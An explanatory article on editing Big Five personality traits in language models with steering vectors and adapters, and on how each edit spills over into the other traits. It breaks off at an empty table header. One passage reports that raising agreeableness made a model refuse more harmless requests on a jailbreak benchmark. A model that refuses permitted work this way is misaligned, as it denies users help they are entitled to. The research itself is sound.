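# How editing one Big Five trait in a language model shifts the other four

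## The Big Five, single-trait edits and how side effects are measured

The Big Five are the broad dimensions psychologists most often use to describe differences in personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, or OCEAN for short. Researchers also apply them to large language models, whose answers show regularities that readers recognise as warmth, anxiety or tidiness. Researchers can score these regularities with a questionnaire or a rater, whether or not the model has a personality in the human sense. They can also change the scores by adding a vector to the model's internal activations or by changing its weights. Such an edit usually aims at one trait, the target. Spillover is any change the edit causes in the other four, the non-target traits.

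### The five traits in a chatbot's answers

The definitions below follow *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2022), an early attempt to give language models a personality test. The examples come from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which prints a model's answers to the same question with a trait raised and with it lowered.

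- Openness is the tendency to be imaginative and willing to try new things. On the subject of painting styles, the model with openness raised wrote that it loved trying new techniques. With openness lowered, it preferred to stick to what it knew.
- Conscientiousness is the tendency to be organised, goal-focused and self-disciplined. For an essay assignment, the raised model gave a six-step plan that ended in careful proofreading, while the lowered one proposed to wing it and then to play video games.
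- Extraversion is the tendency to be outgoing and to draw energy from company. With two free hours to fill, the raised model chose friends at a café and the lowered one chose a book.
- Agreeableness is the tendency to be kind, trusting and tolerant. When a friend turned up late to help with a move, the raised model was glad of the help. The lowered model complained that he would not lift a finger.
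- Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions easily; some studies score it in reverse, as emotional stability. After giving away a surprise party, the raised model protested that it "didn't mean to ruin everything", and the lowered one looked for ways to save the day.

The essay answer may show spillover. The edit lowered conscientiousness, and the text is careless, but it also ends in distress: "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!" Many readers would rate that passage high in neuroticism, a trait the edit did not target, though a single answer is weak evidence.

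### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers called the activation, written **h**. Activation steering changes **h** while the model generates text, without changing the weights, which are the numbers set during training. It usually takes four steps.

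1. Collect texts that express a high level of the trait and texts that express a low level.
2. Run the model over both sets and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, **v** = **μ**(high) − **μ**(low).
4. While the model generates an answer, add a multiple of the vector at that layer: **h′** = **h** + α**v**.

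A positive α raises the trait, a negative α lowers it, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The subtraction in step 3 cancels what the two sets have in common and keeps their average differences, including any that merely accompany the trait in the texts.

The details vary between studies. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues used 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts for each trait, took the activation at the last token of each text, rescaled the difference in means to length one and combined the directions from several layers. To set α, they tested a range of values and looked for the largest that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more on a five-point scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same difference-of-means method for 240 character traits, but the model itself generates the two sets of texts from pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it.

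Averages of two extremes ignore the middle of the scale, so Frising and Balcells (2025) fitted a regression instead in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, recorded its activations while it answered in line with each character's description, and looked for the direction in activation space that best predicted the trait score. They then added that direction to **h** by the same formula. The model's outputs turned to gibberish when α went above 0.4 or below −0.4, whereas Bhandari, Fay and colleagues used values from 4 to 12. Steering strength therefore has to be compared across studies by its effect on the scores, not by the size of α.

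### Changing the weights

The second kind of edit alters the model itself. Let W be one of its weight matrices. Researchers train an adapter, a small correction ΔW, on text that expresses the trait, and then set

W′ = W + sΔW.

The scale s works much as α does. Setting s = 1 adds the adapter as trained, s = 0.5 adds half of it, and s = −1 subtracts it. The most common type of adapter is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which stores ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter stores about 520,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

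Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to amplify and one to suppress each trait. They began with a short description of the character they wanted, which included an instruction not to vary on the other four traits. They then trained the adapter on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject, written by a second, "teacher" model. A further round of training used the model's own reflections on its character. The finished adapters can be scaled, inverted and added to one another by arithmetic on their ΔW matrices.

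Researchers can also change weights by editing a stored association. They find the layer where a model links a cue to its completion, such as a person to a birthplace, and rewrite the weights there so that the cue produces a different completion.

Prompting tells the model to be, say, extraverted or careless, without directly changing its activations or weights. It serves mainly as a baseline for other methods. For example, *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, adapters and steering in a single evaluation. Prompting is a strong baseline, at least for the target trait. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. With prompting alone, the average trait score was 5.0 when the prompt asked for a high level and 1.6 when it asked for a low one. The best adapters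 reached 5.0 and 1.3.

### The BIG5-CHAT dataset

The texts used to build a steering vector matter as much as the formula. Several studies take theirs from BIG5-CHAT, a dataset that Li and colleagues built. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues use it, and so does *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026). The dataset holds 100,000 short dialogues, each with one opening line and one reply. Each trait has 20,000 dialogues, half with a high-trait reply and half with a low-trait one.

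Li and colleagues used language models to generate the replies. They first trained five "expert" models, one for each trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts whose writers had Big Five scores. They then drew 10,000 everyday social scenarios from an existing collection and had a general model write the replies, with the relevant expert shifting the odds of each next word towards the high or low end of the trait. Each scenario has ten replies to the same opening line, a high and a low one for each trait. This design works well for a difference of means because the high and low replies share a topic, so subtracting one mean from the other removes its effect.

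However, each reply is labeled for only one trait, and the construction does not hold the other four constant. The Facebook authors were people, and the traits are somewhat correlated in people. If agreeable authors also tended to write calmly, the agreeableness vector will partly encode calmness.

### Questionnaires and judges

Most of the scores come from three instruments. The oldest is the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), a questionnaire designed for humans, with 44 short statements that the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to *Personality in weight space*, a project site on trait adapters, 28 of the items are keyed forwards and 16 in reverse. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item like "tends to be quiet" indicates low extraversion, so the scorer flips its rating before averaging.

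TRAIT was made for language models. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, expanded 71 items from two human questionnaires into 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations, covering the Big Five and three socially hostile traits. One extraversion item describes someone who walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends has made the walks sociable instead of peaceful. Two of the four options suit a person high in extraversion (keep the social walks, or bring a new friend to a mindfulness class) and two suit a person low in it (walk alone, or take up a quiet hobby). Scoring uses the probability the model gives each option rather than a written answer, and averages over two orderings of the options in case their position affects the result. On a sample of 200, two psychologists who guessed whether an option was "high"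 or "low" agreed with the labels 97.5% of the time.

The third instrument is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads free text and rates how strongly it expresses a trait. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues gave the judge the trait's name and a list of what to look for (for neuroticism, these were emotional instability, anxiety, moodiness, vulnerability to stress and negative affect), and had it rate the text from 1 to 5. *The Assistant Axis* uses scores from 0 to 100. Baines and colleagues use a judge that scores from −4 to 4 and calibrated it against a human-validated panel.

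An interview-style BFI combines a questionnaire with a judge. The researcher turns each statement into an open question, and the judge rates the reply. The choice of method affects scores even before any edit. When Li and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate the BFI statements directly, it scored 3.0 or 3.1 on every trait. When Bhandari, Fay and colleagues interviewed the same unedited model, its scores ranged from 1.6 on neuroticism to 4.2 on agreeableness. A baseline is therefore valid only for the instrument that produced it. Judges and questionnaires also have weaknesses that bear on how much of the measured spillover is real.

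### The cross-trait matrix

Many steering studies score only the trait they set out to change. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues scored only the target trait, and *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) leaves a five-way benchmark of effects on the other traits to future work. To detect spillover, researchers need to measure all five traits after every edit. The results fit naturally in a cross-trait matrix, with a row for each edited trait, a column for each measured trait, and the change in score in each cell. The diagonal shows the intended effects, and the other twenty cells show the spillover.

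A change in score can be measured in two ways. The high-minus-low contrast is the score after raising the target trait minus the score after lowering it. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports this contrast in its matrices. Steering openness in Llama-3-8B produced a contrast of 3.1 points on openness itself, on the five-point scale, and −3.5 on neuroticism. The shift from baseline is the score after one edit minus the unedited model's score, so each matrix cell needs two numbers, one for raising the target trait and one for lowering it.

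The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone edits extraversion and measures three traits from 1 to 5.

| Measured trait | Unedited | Extraversion raised | Extraversion lowered | High-minus-low contrast | Shift when raised | Shift when lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (target) | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Openness | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
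| Conscientiousness | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Conscientiousness fell by 0.8 under both edits, more than openness moved under either. The contrast subtracts one edit's result from the other's, so the equal falls cancel out and openness appears to be the only non-target trait that moved.

If S₊ is the shift when the target is raised and S₋ is the shift when it is lowered, the contrast is S₊ − S₋. The contrast leaves out the average of the two, (S₊ + S₋)/2, which is the part of the change that does not depend on the direction of the edit. In the table, this average is zero for openness and −0.8 for conscientiousness. It may be drift, a change that the editing procedure causes whichever trait it targets, but readers cannot check this if a study publishes only contrasts. Leaving drift out may be an advantage when studying whether two traits are linked, but it is a serious omission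 for someone who wants to deploy the edited model, since users will experience the whole shift.

Shifts from baseline also depend on headroom, because a trait that starts near the top of the scale cannot rise much. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues report an agreeableness score of 4.2 for unedited Llama-3-8B, 4.5 after raising and 1.3 after lowering. The contrast between the raised and lowered scores is 3.2, but 2.9 of it comes from the lowering edit. Neuroticism starts at 1.6, so it can fall only to 1.0, but it climbs to 4.0 after raising. The same limits apply to a non-target trait, so a small shift may mean that its link to the edited trait is weak or that its score was already near the end of the scale.

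### Correlation across strengths

Some researchers apply one edit at several strengths and correlate the strength with the resulting scores, a method that is older than steering. Caron and Srivastava placed sentences such as "I am never the life of the party" before a questionnaire, varied the adverb in five steps from "never" to "always", and compared the expected change in the trait with the observed change. For single questionnaire items, the median correlation was 0.84 for BERT and 0.81 for GPT-2.

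A correlation of this kind measures how regularly a score follows the edit, but not how far the score moves, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. If a non-target trait scores 3.96, 3.98, 4.00, 4.02 and 4.04 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, yet the total movement is 0.08 points, which no reader would notice. A trait that rose from 2.0 to 4.0 in equal steps would have the same correlation. The slope, meaning points of score per unit of strength, distinguishes the two cases, at 0.02 for the first trait and 0.5 for the second.

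In *PERSONA* (2026), the steering vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.601. When the researchers steered "nervous" alone at varying strengths, carelessness rose along with nervousness, as the correlation would predict, but only 18% as much.

The correlation can also miss a large effect. In the invented example, if conscientiousness scores are 3.2, 3.6, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 over the five strengths, the correlation is exactly zero even though the score drops by 0.8 at both ends. Again, only a comparison with the unedited model shows the change.

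## The view that each trait can be adjusted nearly on its own

Researchers who hold this view treat a model's personality as a position in a space with one axis for each trait. A good edit moves the model along one axis and leaves the other four coordinates roughly unchanged. An operator could then adjust each trait separately, for instance to make a tutor livelier without making it careless.

None of these researchers claims perfect independence, and they disagree about where the independence comes from. *PERSONA* and Frising and Balcells describe the directions for the five traits as already approximately orthogonal, or nearly at right angles, in the unedited model. *The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) starts from the same premise. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* and *Persona Cartography* rely more on careful training, which they say can separate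 traits that may overlap at first.

The four studies that tested edits also scored different things afterwards, and only *Persona Cartography* covers a whole cross-trait matrix.

| Study | Edit | Scores after changing a single trait |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Cartography* | Adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and five other models | All five traits in Llama's free text |
| *PERSONA* | Steering vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | The target, plus one or two other traits in a few tests |
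| Frising and Balcells | Steering directions for Llama 3.3 70B | Extraversion only |
| *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* | Steering vectors for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B | The target only (all five for a three-trait profile) |

### How Baines and colleagues trained ten adapters

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the ten adapters that Baines and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a modified version of Open Character Training, an existing three-stage recipe.

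The researchers first write a constitution, a list of first-person statements that describes the character they want. According to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, a page by a project that reused the ten constitutions, each has twelve statements, two for each of six facets, the narrower qualities that make up a trait. One statement for high openness, for example, has the assistant score high on the "Fantasy" facet. The facets make it hard to follow the instruction not to vary on the other four traits. Low conscientiousness includes low self-efficacy, described as "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting", and a judge could easily count self-doubt as neuroticism.

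The second stage turns the constitution into training data. The teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes a preferred and a rejected answer to an everyday question, such as how to stop missing deadlines at work. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the adapter to minimise

−log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]).

Here Δ is the adapter's change to the log-probability of an answer, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

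The adapter learns only from the difference between the two answers, so it matters who writes them. In the original recipe, the teacher wrote the preferred answer and the model in training wrote the rejected one. The answers then differed in authorship as well as in the trait, so an adapter could lower its loss by learning the teacher's general style. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both answers. They report that this gave a cleaner direction and weaker correlations, and helped the raising and lowering adapters push in opposite directions.

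In the third stage, the researchers fine-tune the model on its self-reflections and on conversations it holds with itself in character. They want the model to describe itself as high or low in the trait as well as to behave that way.

### What the ten adapters changed

An LLM judge scored Llama's free text on all five traits, from −4 to 4. Each of the ten adapters moved its target trait in the intended direction, and by more than it moved any other trait. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports that eight of ten adapters did the same in a repeat on Qwen3.5-4B.

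This ordering is a lenient test of independence, since an adapter that raised its target by 3.0 points and another trait by 2.9 would pass. The scale can also change the ordering. Baines and colleagues plot each shift as a percentage of the largest one possible in that direction, so a smaller shift in points can be a larger percentage. Unedited Llama, for example, scores 2 on openness and can rise by two points or fall by six, so a one-point rise is half of the maximum and a one-point fall is a sixth.

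Baines and colleagues also tested whether the adapters combine. Sun, Baek and Kim, in *Personality Vector*, had earlier built personality edits by subtracting a pre-trained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned one, and then merged the differences. The arithmetic for two adapters is similar:

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂.

Baines and colleagues added the adapter that lowers conscientiousness to the one that raises extraversion. Each of these two traits scored close to where it had with its own adapter alone. The combined effect on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism was harder to predict. In another test, they varied the scales of the openness and neuroticism adapters together, and the two scores responded relatively independently.

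Adapters whose effects add up can still shift traits they weren't meant to change. Two adapters that each raise neuroticism by half a point as a side effect would together raise it by a full point. But additivity makes this spillover correctable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extraversion adapter raises extraversion by 2 points and openness by 0.5, while the openness adapter raises openness by 2 and leaves extraversion alone. Adding the whole extraversion adapter and subtracting a quarter of the openness adapter raises extraversion by 2 points and leaves openness unchanged.

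The same method works for all five traits. Let M be the matrix whose rows give each adapter's effect on the five traits at scale 1. If M is invertible, an operator can solve **s**M = **t** for the scales **s** that produce any desired shifts **t**. The traits would then be separately adjustable even if every adapter also shifted traits other than its target. This holds only while the effects stay additive, and the less predictable scores on the three remaining traits suggest that they may not.

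Combining adapters helped on WildJailbreak, a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. Raising agreeableness alone made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones. When Baines and colleagues added the conscientiousness adapter, compliance with harmful requests still fell, and compliance with harmless ones changed little. But with five adapters on at once, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mostly held up only until the adapters' scales added up to about 2. Above that, accuracy was much more likely to fall.

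The other five models are Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion. Baines and colleagues measured traits in these models only with the multiple-choice test TRAIT, which captures how a model describes itself more than how it writes. The finding that each adapter moves its own trait most in free text therefore comes only from Llama-3.1-8B. Across all six models, they report that each target score moves mostly in one direction as the adapter's scale increases and that the effects of combined adapters roughly add up, but neither result rules out spillover.

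The recipe seems robust. Adapters made with a different teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, behaved essentially the same way. The effects also stayed strong when the researchers cut the rank from 64 to 1, so that each ΔW responds to only one direction in its input and changes only one direction in its output.

Baines and colleagues state that the adapters are not completely independent, and they suggest several reasons. The constitutions may need better wording. The teacher may associate one trait with another, which would carry the association into the preference pairs. The model in training may also associate traits when it reflects on itself. Both models could have learned these associations from the same text, and the traits are somewhat correlated in people too. The procedure may also add changes of its own, since a control adapter meant to leave all five traits alone still altered the model's behaviour.

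Human traits may also be poor axes for describing a language model. To look for better ones, Baines and colleagues generated 2,500 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, asked the model 72 forced-choice questions after each, and ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together. The four resulting factors were tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Training did not change initiative on its own either, since an adapter trained to raise it and another trained to lower it both reduced epistemic caution.

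### What right angles imply

The steering studies rely more on geometry. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a linear formula, **w**ⱼ·**h** + bⱼ, recovers a model's level of trait j from its activation **h**. Steering trait i with strength α adds α**w**ᵢ to **h**, which changes the reading for trait j by α(**w**ⱼ·**w**ᵢ). If **w**ᵢ and **w**ⱼ are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so steering trait i doesn't change the reading for trait j at any value of α.

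That argument covers only one layer. Later layers transform the shifted activation before the model produces a word, and the dot product doesn't measure the effect of those transformations. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are also usually close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.01 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that the traits can be adjusted separately until researchers show that each direction tracks its trait.

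Frising and Balcells partly show this. They described each of their 406 characters using the short explanations that Llama gave when it answered a questionnaire as that character. Llama's answer for Tony Soprano, for example, was to disagree that he felt little concern for others, and its explanation mentioned his loyalty to family and friends. Its answer for Logan Roy, the patriarch in *Succession*, was to strongly agree. The researchers then gave Llama each description with ten questions, ranging from one about a difficult decision to one about the primary colours, and averaged the activations of characters with the same score before fitting the regression.

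The resulting directions for different traits had low inner products with each other. Directions for the same trait were reasonably similar when the researchers took activations from different parts of the text. The directions also separated adjectives typical of each trait's high end from those typical of its low end, although the regression had not used those adjectives. But many other directions would have fitted equally well. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 averaged activations with which to set 8,192 weights.

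The behavioural evidence is more limited. Frising and Balcells tested steering on extraversion by showing Llama ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five typical of introverts, and asking it to pick the five that suited it best. With the most reliable vector, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted as α rose. Every statement concerned extraversion, so the test could not detect changes in other traits. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and it had no visible effect on the forced choice when the prompt included a character description. Frising and Balcells infer independence from the angles and do not report scores for the other four traits.

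### Angles and side effects in PERSONA

In *PERSONA*, Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each trait. They call these approximately orthogonal too, but some pairs overlap substantially. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.751, or an angle of about 41 degrees, and those for "outgoing" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.635. They attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. They argue that the overlaps do little practical harm because the side effects are small and add up predictably.

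Their headline figure does not show whether steering one trait leaves the others unchanged, because PersonalityBench scores only the target trait. It asks about 90 situational questions per trait, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer shows the intended end of the trait. The scores for the two ends are added, for a maximum of 10. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning with an adapter and 8.39 for a prompt with a single adjective. This is strong evidence that steering produces the intended trait, but a vector that made the model both outgoing and careless would lose no marks on extraversion for the carelessness.

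Feng and colleagues measured side effects for a few pairs of traits. In one experiment they kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At the layer that worked best, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 on a 100-point scale, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They calculate that the compassionate vector moved agreeableness 8.8 times as much as extraversion on average, and the pattern held at four neighbouring layers. But both traits were already near the top of the scale. Extraversion was 45.4 without steering, and the experiment does not show how far the compassionate vector would move it from there.

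A second experiment steered openness and neuroticism, separately and together, at strength 1. It also scored carelessness, the low end of conscientiousness.

| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The inventive vector changed almost nothing but its own trait. It raised the inventiveness score by 25.1 points, carelessness by 0.7 and nervousness not at all, even though the steering study by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found strong coupling between openness and neuroticism. However, the nervousness score was only 13.0, so it had little room to fall. The nervous vector had a larger side effect, raising carelessness by 7.7 points, or 24% of the 32.6-point rise in nervousness. The side effects still added up as predicted. The starting carelessness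 score of 2.8 plus the increases of 0.7 and 7.7 equals 11.2, exactly the score with both vectors on.

These results support near-independence for the pairs that Feng and colleagues chose. The second experiment lacks extraversion and agreeableness scores, as well as behavioural tests of the two most closely aligned pairs above, calm with dependable and outgoing with careless. When Feng and colleagues subtracted the compassionate vector from the outgoing one, the model's questionnaire answers stayed high in extraversion while agreeableness fell. The two traits can therefore move in opposite directions, but this takes two vectors.

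### Training each vector on shifted activations

Florian Hoppe and colleagues start from a less favourable finding in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. When they trained the five vectors for Llama-3-8B independently, the vectors overlapped significantly, for example extraversion with openness. Overlap was only part of the difficulty in steering several traits at once, because each vector also acts at its own layer. An early vector changes the activations that reach a later one, and the later vector was not trained on activations changed in this way.

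Their remedy, sequential adaptive steering, trains the vectors one after another.

1. Fit a logistic regression that separates the activations of high and low texts for the first trait, using about 5,000 pairs from BIG5-CHAT. Its weights become the vector **v**₁.
2. Add **v**₁ at random strengths while the model reads the texts for the second trait.
3. Fit the second classifier to a mixture of these shifted activations and ordinary ones. Its weights become **v**₂.
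4. Continue through the remaining traits, with all the earlier vectors switched on at random strengths.

The random shifts act as noise. A classifier that relied on the direction of the earlier shift would misclassify the second trait whenever the strength of **v**₁ changed, so training pushes **v**₂ towards a direction that the shift does not affect. As a result, the cosines between the vectors fell sharply in Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B.

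Hoppe and colleagues choose a layer for each trait using the Fisher ratio, (μ₊ − μ₋)²/(σ₊² + σ₋²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the high (+) and low (−) texts along the vector. The ratio is largest where the two groups are farthest apart relative to the spread within them.

The main test aimed for a profile with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model wrote a short answer to each questionnaire item, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower is better.

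| Llama-3-8B | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Sequential vectors | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Independent vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |

The sequential vectors moved every target by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The independent vectors moved none by more than 0.4, and perplexity nearly tripled. The sequential vectors are clearly better for setting several traits together, but Hoppe and colleagues note that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active.

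The profile called for openness and conscientiousness to stay neutral. Hoppe and colleagues plot all five traits and describe the interference as minimal, and in their poster for *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* they use the stronger phrase "without interference". Their numerical results don't include openness or conscientiousness.

Even complete figures for this profile would not show what a single-trait edit does, because the profile changes three traits at once. If raising extraversion increased openness by 0.5 and raising neuroticism lowered it by 0.5, the combined edit would leave openness unchanged even though each edit alone would shift it. Spillover among the three target traits would be hidden too. If lowering agreeableness also raised neuroticism, the extra neuroticism would count as progress towards the profile.

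For single-trait edits, Hoppe and colleagues plot the target's score against steering strength for three traits, but they don't report how each edit affects the four traits it doesn't target. The method also gives no reason to expect less spillover from the first vector trained, because that vector comes from unshifted activations, just as in independent training. An edit that uses only that vector is therefore ordinary steering.

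One of the printed answers shows how easily steering one trait can affect the scores for the others. The item "has few artistic interests" measures openness in reverse. The unedited model replied that it was not particularly interested in art or music. The steered model called itself a diva who always had to be the star of the show. That reply sounds like extraversion, but the judge had to score it for openness.

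## The view that the traits are coupled

On this view, a language model learns the five traits as overlapping patterns, so editing one also shifts most of the others. The main evidence comes from *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, which Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim published in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026. They steered each trait in turn in two models and scored all five traits every time, which most of the studies reporting near-independence had not done. They then repeated the tests with steering vectors altered to reduce or remove the overlap between them.

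The researchers steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct with vectors built from high and low BIG5-CHAT texts, using the method from the group's earlier paper. Each vector acts at two layers. The first is fixed for each trait. The researchers chose it beforehand by slightly pushing the model at every layer and finding where next-word probabilities changed most. The second is the layer that responds most to the current prompt, and it gets a fifth of the weight. The models answered interview-style BFI questions with no steering, with positive steering and with negative steering of equal strength. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits, apparently using only the questions written for the steered trait.

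### Steering openness in Llama

The openness results in Llama show the pattern most clearly. The researchers had made the vectors behind these figures exactly perpendicular, and each figure is the high result minus the low result.

| Measured trait | Contrast | Size relative to the change in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (target) | +2.90 | 100% |
| Conscientiousness | +1.90 | 66% |
| Extraversion | +3.00 | 103% |
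| Agreeableness | +2.70 | 93% |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | 103% |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, so no contrast can exceed 4 points. An edit meant to change openness shifted extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it shifted openness.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim describe the change in neuroticism as the result of increasing openness, but most of it probably came from lowering openness. A contrast of −3.00 on a scale that starts at 1 means that the model scored at least 4.0 on neuroticism when openness was lowered. In the earlier paper, unedited Llama scored 1.6. If it started near that level here, lowering openness added at least 2.4 points, and raising openness can have removed at most 0.6. Someone who only wanted a more open model might therefore see little change in its neuroticism.

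### The full matrices

The table below combines the cross-trait matrices that Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report for the two models with perpendicular vectors. The intended effects are in bold.

| Edited trait | Model | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Llama | **2.90** | 1.90 | 3.00 | 2.70 | −3.00 |
| Openness | Ministral | **3.10** | 2.30 | 2.70 | 2.80 | −2.50 |
| Conscientiousness | Llama | 1.44 | **2.89** | −1.11 | 2.56 | −2.00 |
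| Conscientiousness | Ministral | 1.11 | **2.44** | 0.67 | 2.00 | −1.56 |
| Extraversion | Llama | 1.88 | −0.38 | **3.00** | 1.25 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | Ministral | 2.38 | 2.13 | **3.25** | 3.00 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | Llama | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.44 | **3.67** | −3.11 |
| Agreeableness | Ministral | 2.00 | 0.56 | 2.22 | **2.78** | −2.33 |
| Neuroticism | Llama | −1.38 | −2.50 | −1.63 | −3.13 | **3.25** |
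| Neuroticism | Ministral | −0.50 | −0.88 | −1.13 | −0.50 | **−0.13** |

In Llama, the target trait moved by 3.1 points on average and the non-target traits by 2.2. In Ministral, leaving out the neuroticism edit, the averages were 2.9 and 2.0. Average spillover was 69% of the average target effect in both models.

The neuroticism edit failed in Ministral. It barely changed neuroticism, and the small change had the wrong sign. Part of the reason may be that unedited Ministral scored 1.0 on neuroticism in the earlier paper, the lowest possible score, so no edit could lower it further. That doesn't explain why the raising edit did so little. Ministral can write text that the judge rates as neurotic. The contrast of −2.50 in the openness row means that its answers scored at least 3.5 on neuroticism when the researchers lowered openness. The other four vectors all changed neuroticism more than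 the neuroticism vector did. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim attribute the failure to how Ministral was trained and aligned.

### How much the original vectors overlap

The group's earlier paper has the angles between the five trait vectors before any correction. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues report these cosines:

| | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.334 | 0.682 | 0.373 | −0.479 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.036 | 0.334 | −0.411 |
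| Extraversion | | | 0.246 | −0.456 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −0.554 |

Only the conscientiousness and extraversion directions are close to perpendicular. Openness and extraversion are 47 degrees apart. These overlaps are far larger than those between random directions. They conflict with the results of Feng and colleagues and of Frising and Balcells, who describe approximately perpendicular directions but built their vectors from different material.

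Bhandari, Fay and colleagues made all five vectors perpendicular and report that steering became substantially weaker. They suggest that the traits share some meaning that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the vectors outside the range of activations the model normally produces. They ended up separating only the pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.5, which in this table are openness with extraversion and agreeableness with neuroticism.

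### Six versions of the vectors

The later paper tests this more systematically, using six versions of the vectors, C0 to C5. Let **D** be the matrix whose five rows are the unit-length trait vectors, and let **G** = **DD**ᵀ be the five-by-five matrix of cosines between them.

- C0 leaves the vectors as they are.
- C1, "soft symmetric whitening", adjusts all five together: **D′** = ((1 − γ)**G** + γ**I**)^(−1/2) **D**. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value leaves more of the overlap in place.
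- C2 takes the vectors in order and subtracts from each one whatever it shares with those before it: **d**ᵢ ← **d**ᵢ − (**d**ᵢ·**d**ⱼ)**d**ⱼ. The first vector keeps its direction and the last loses the most, so the result depends on the order.
- C3 makes the same subtraction only for pairs whose cosine is above 0.5 in size.
- C4 also applies only to those pairs, but subtracts half of the shared part.
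- C5 makes all five exactly perpendicular without favouring any of them: **D′** = **G**^(−1/2)**D**. The new table of cosines is **G**^(−1/2)**GG**^(−1/2) = **I**, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal.

The next table averages the results over the edited traits. "Largest spillover" is the biggest change in any non-target trait, regardless of sign. The Ministral averages leave out the failed neuroticism edit.

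| Version | Largest cosine left (Llama) | Llama, target | Llama, largest spillover | Ministral, target | Ministral, largest spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
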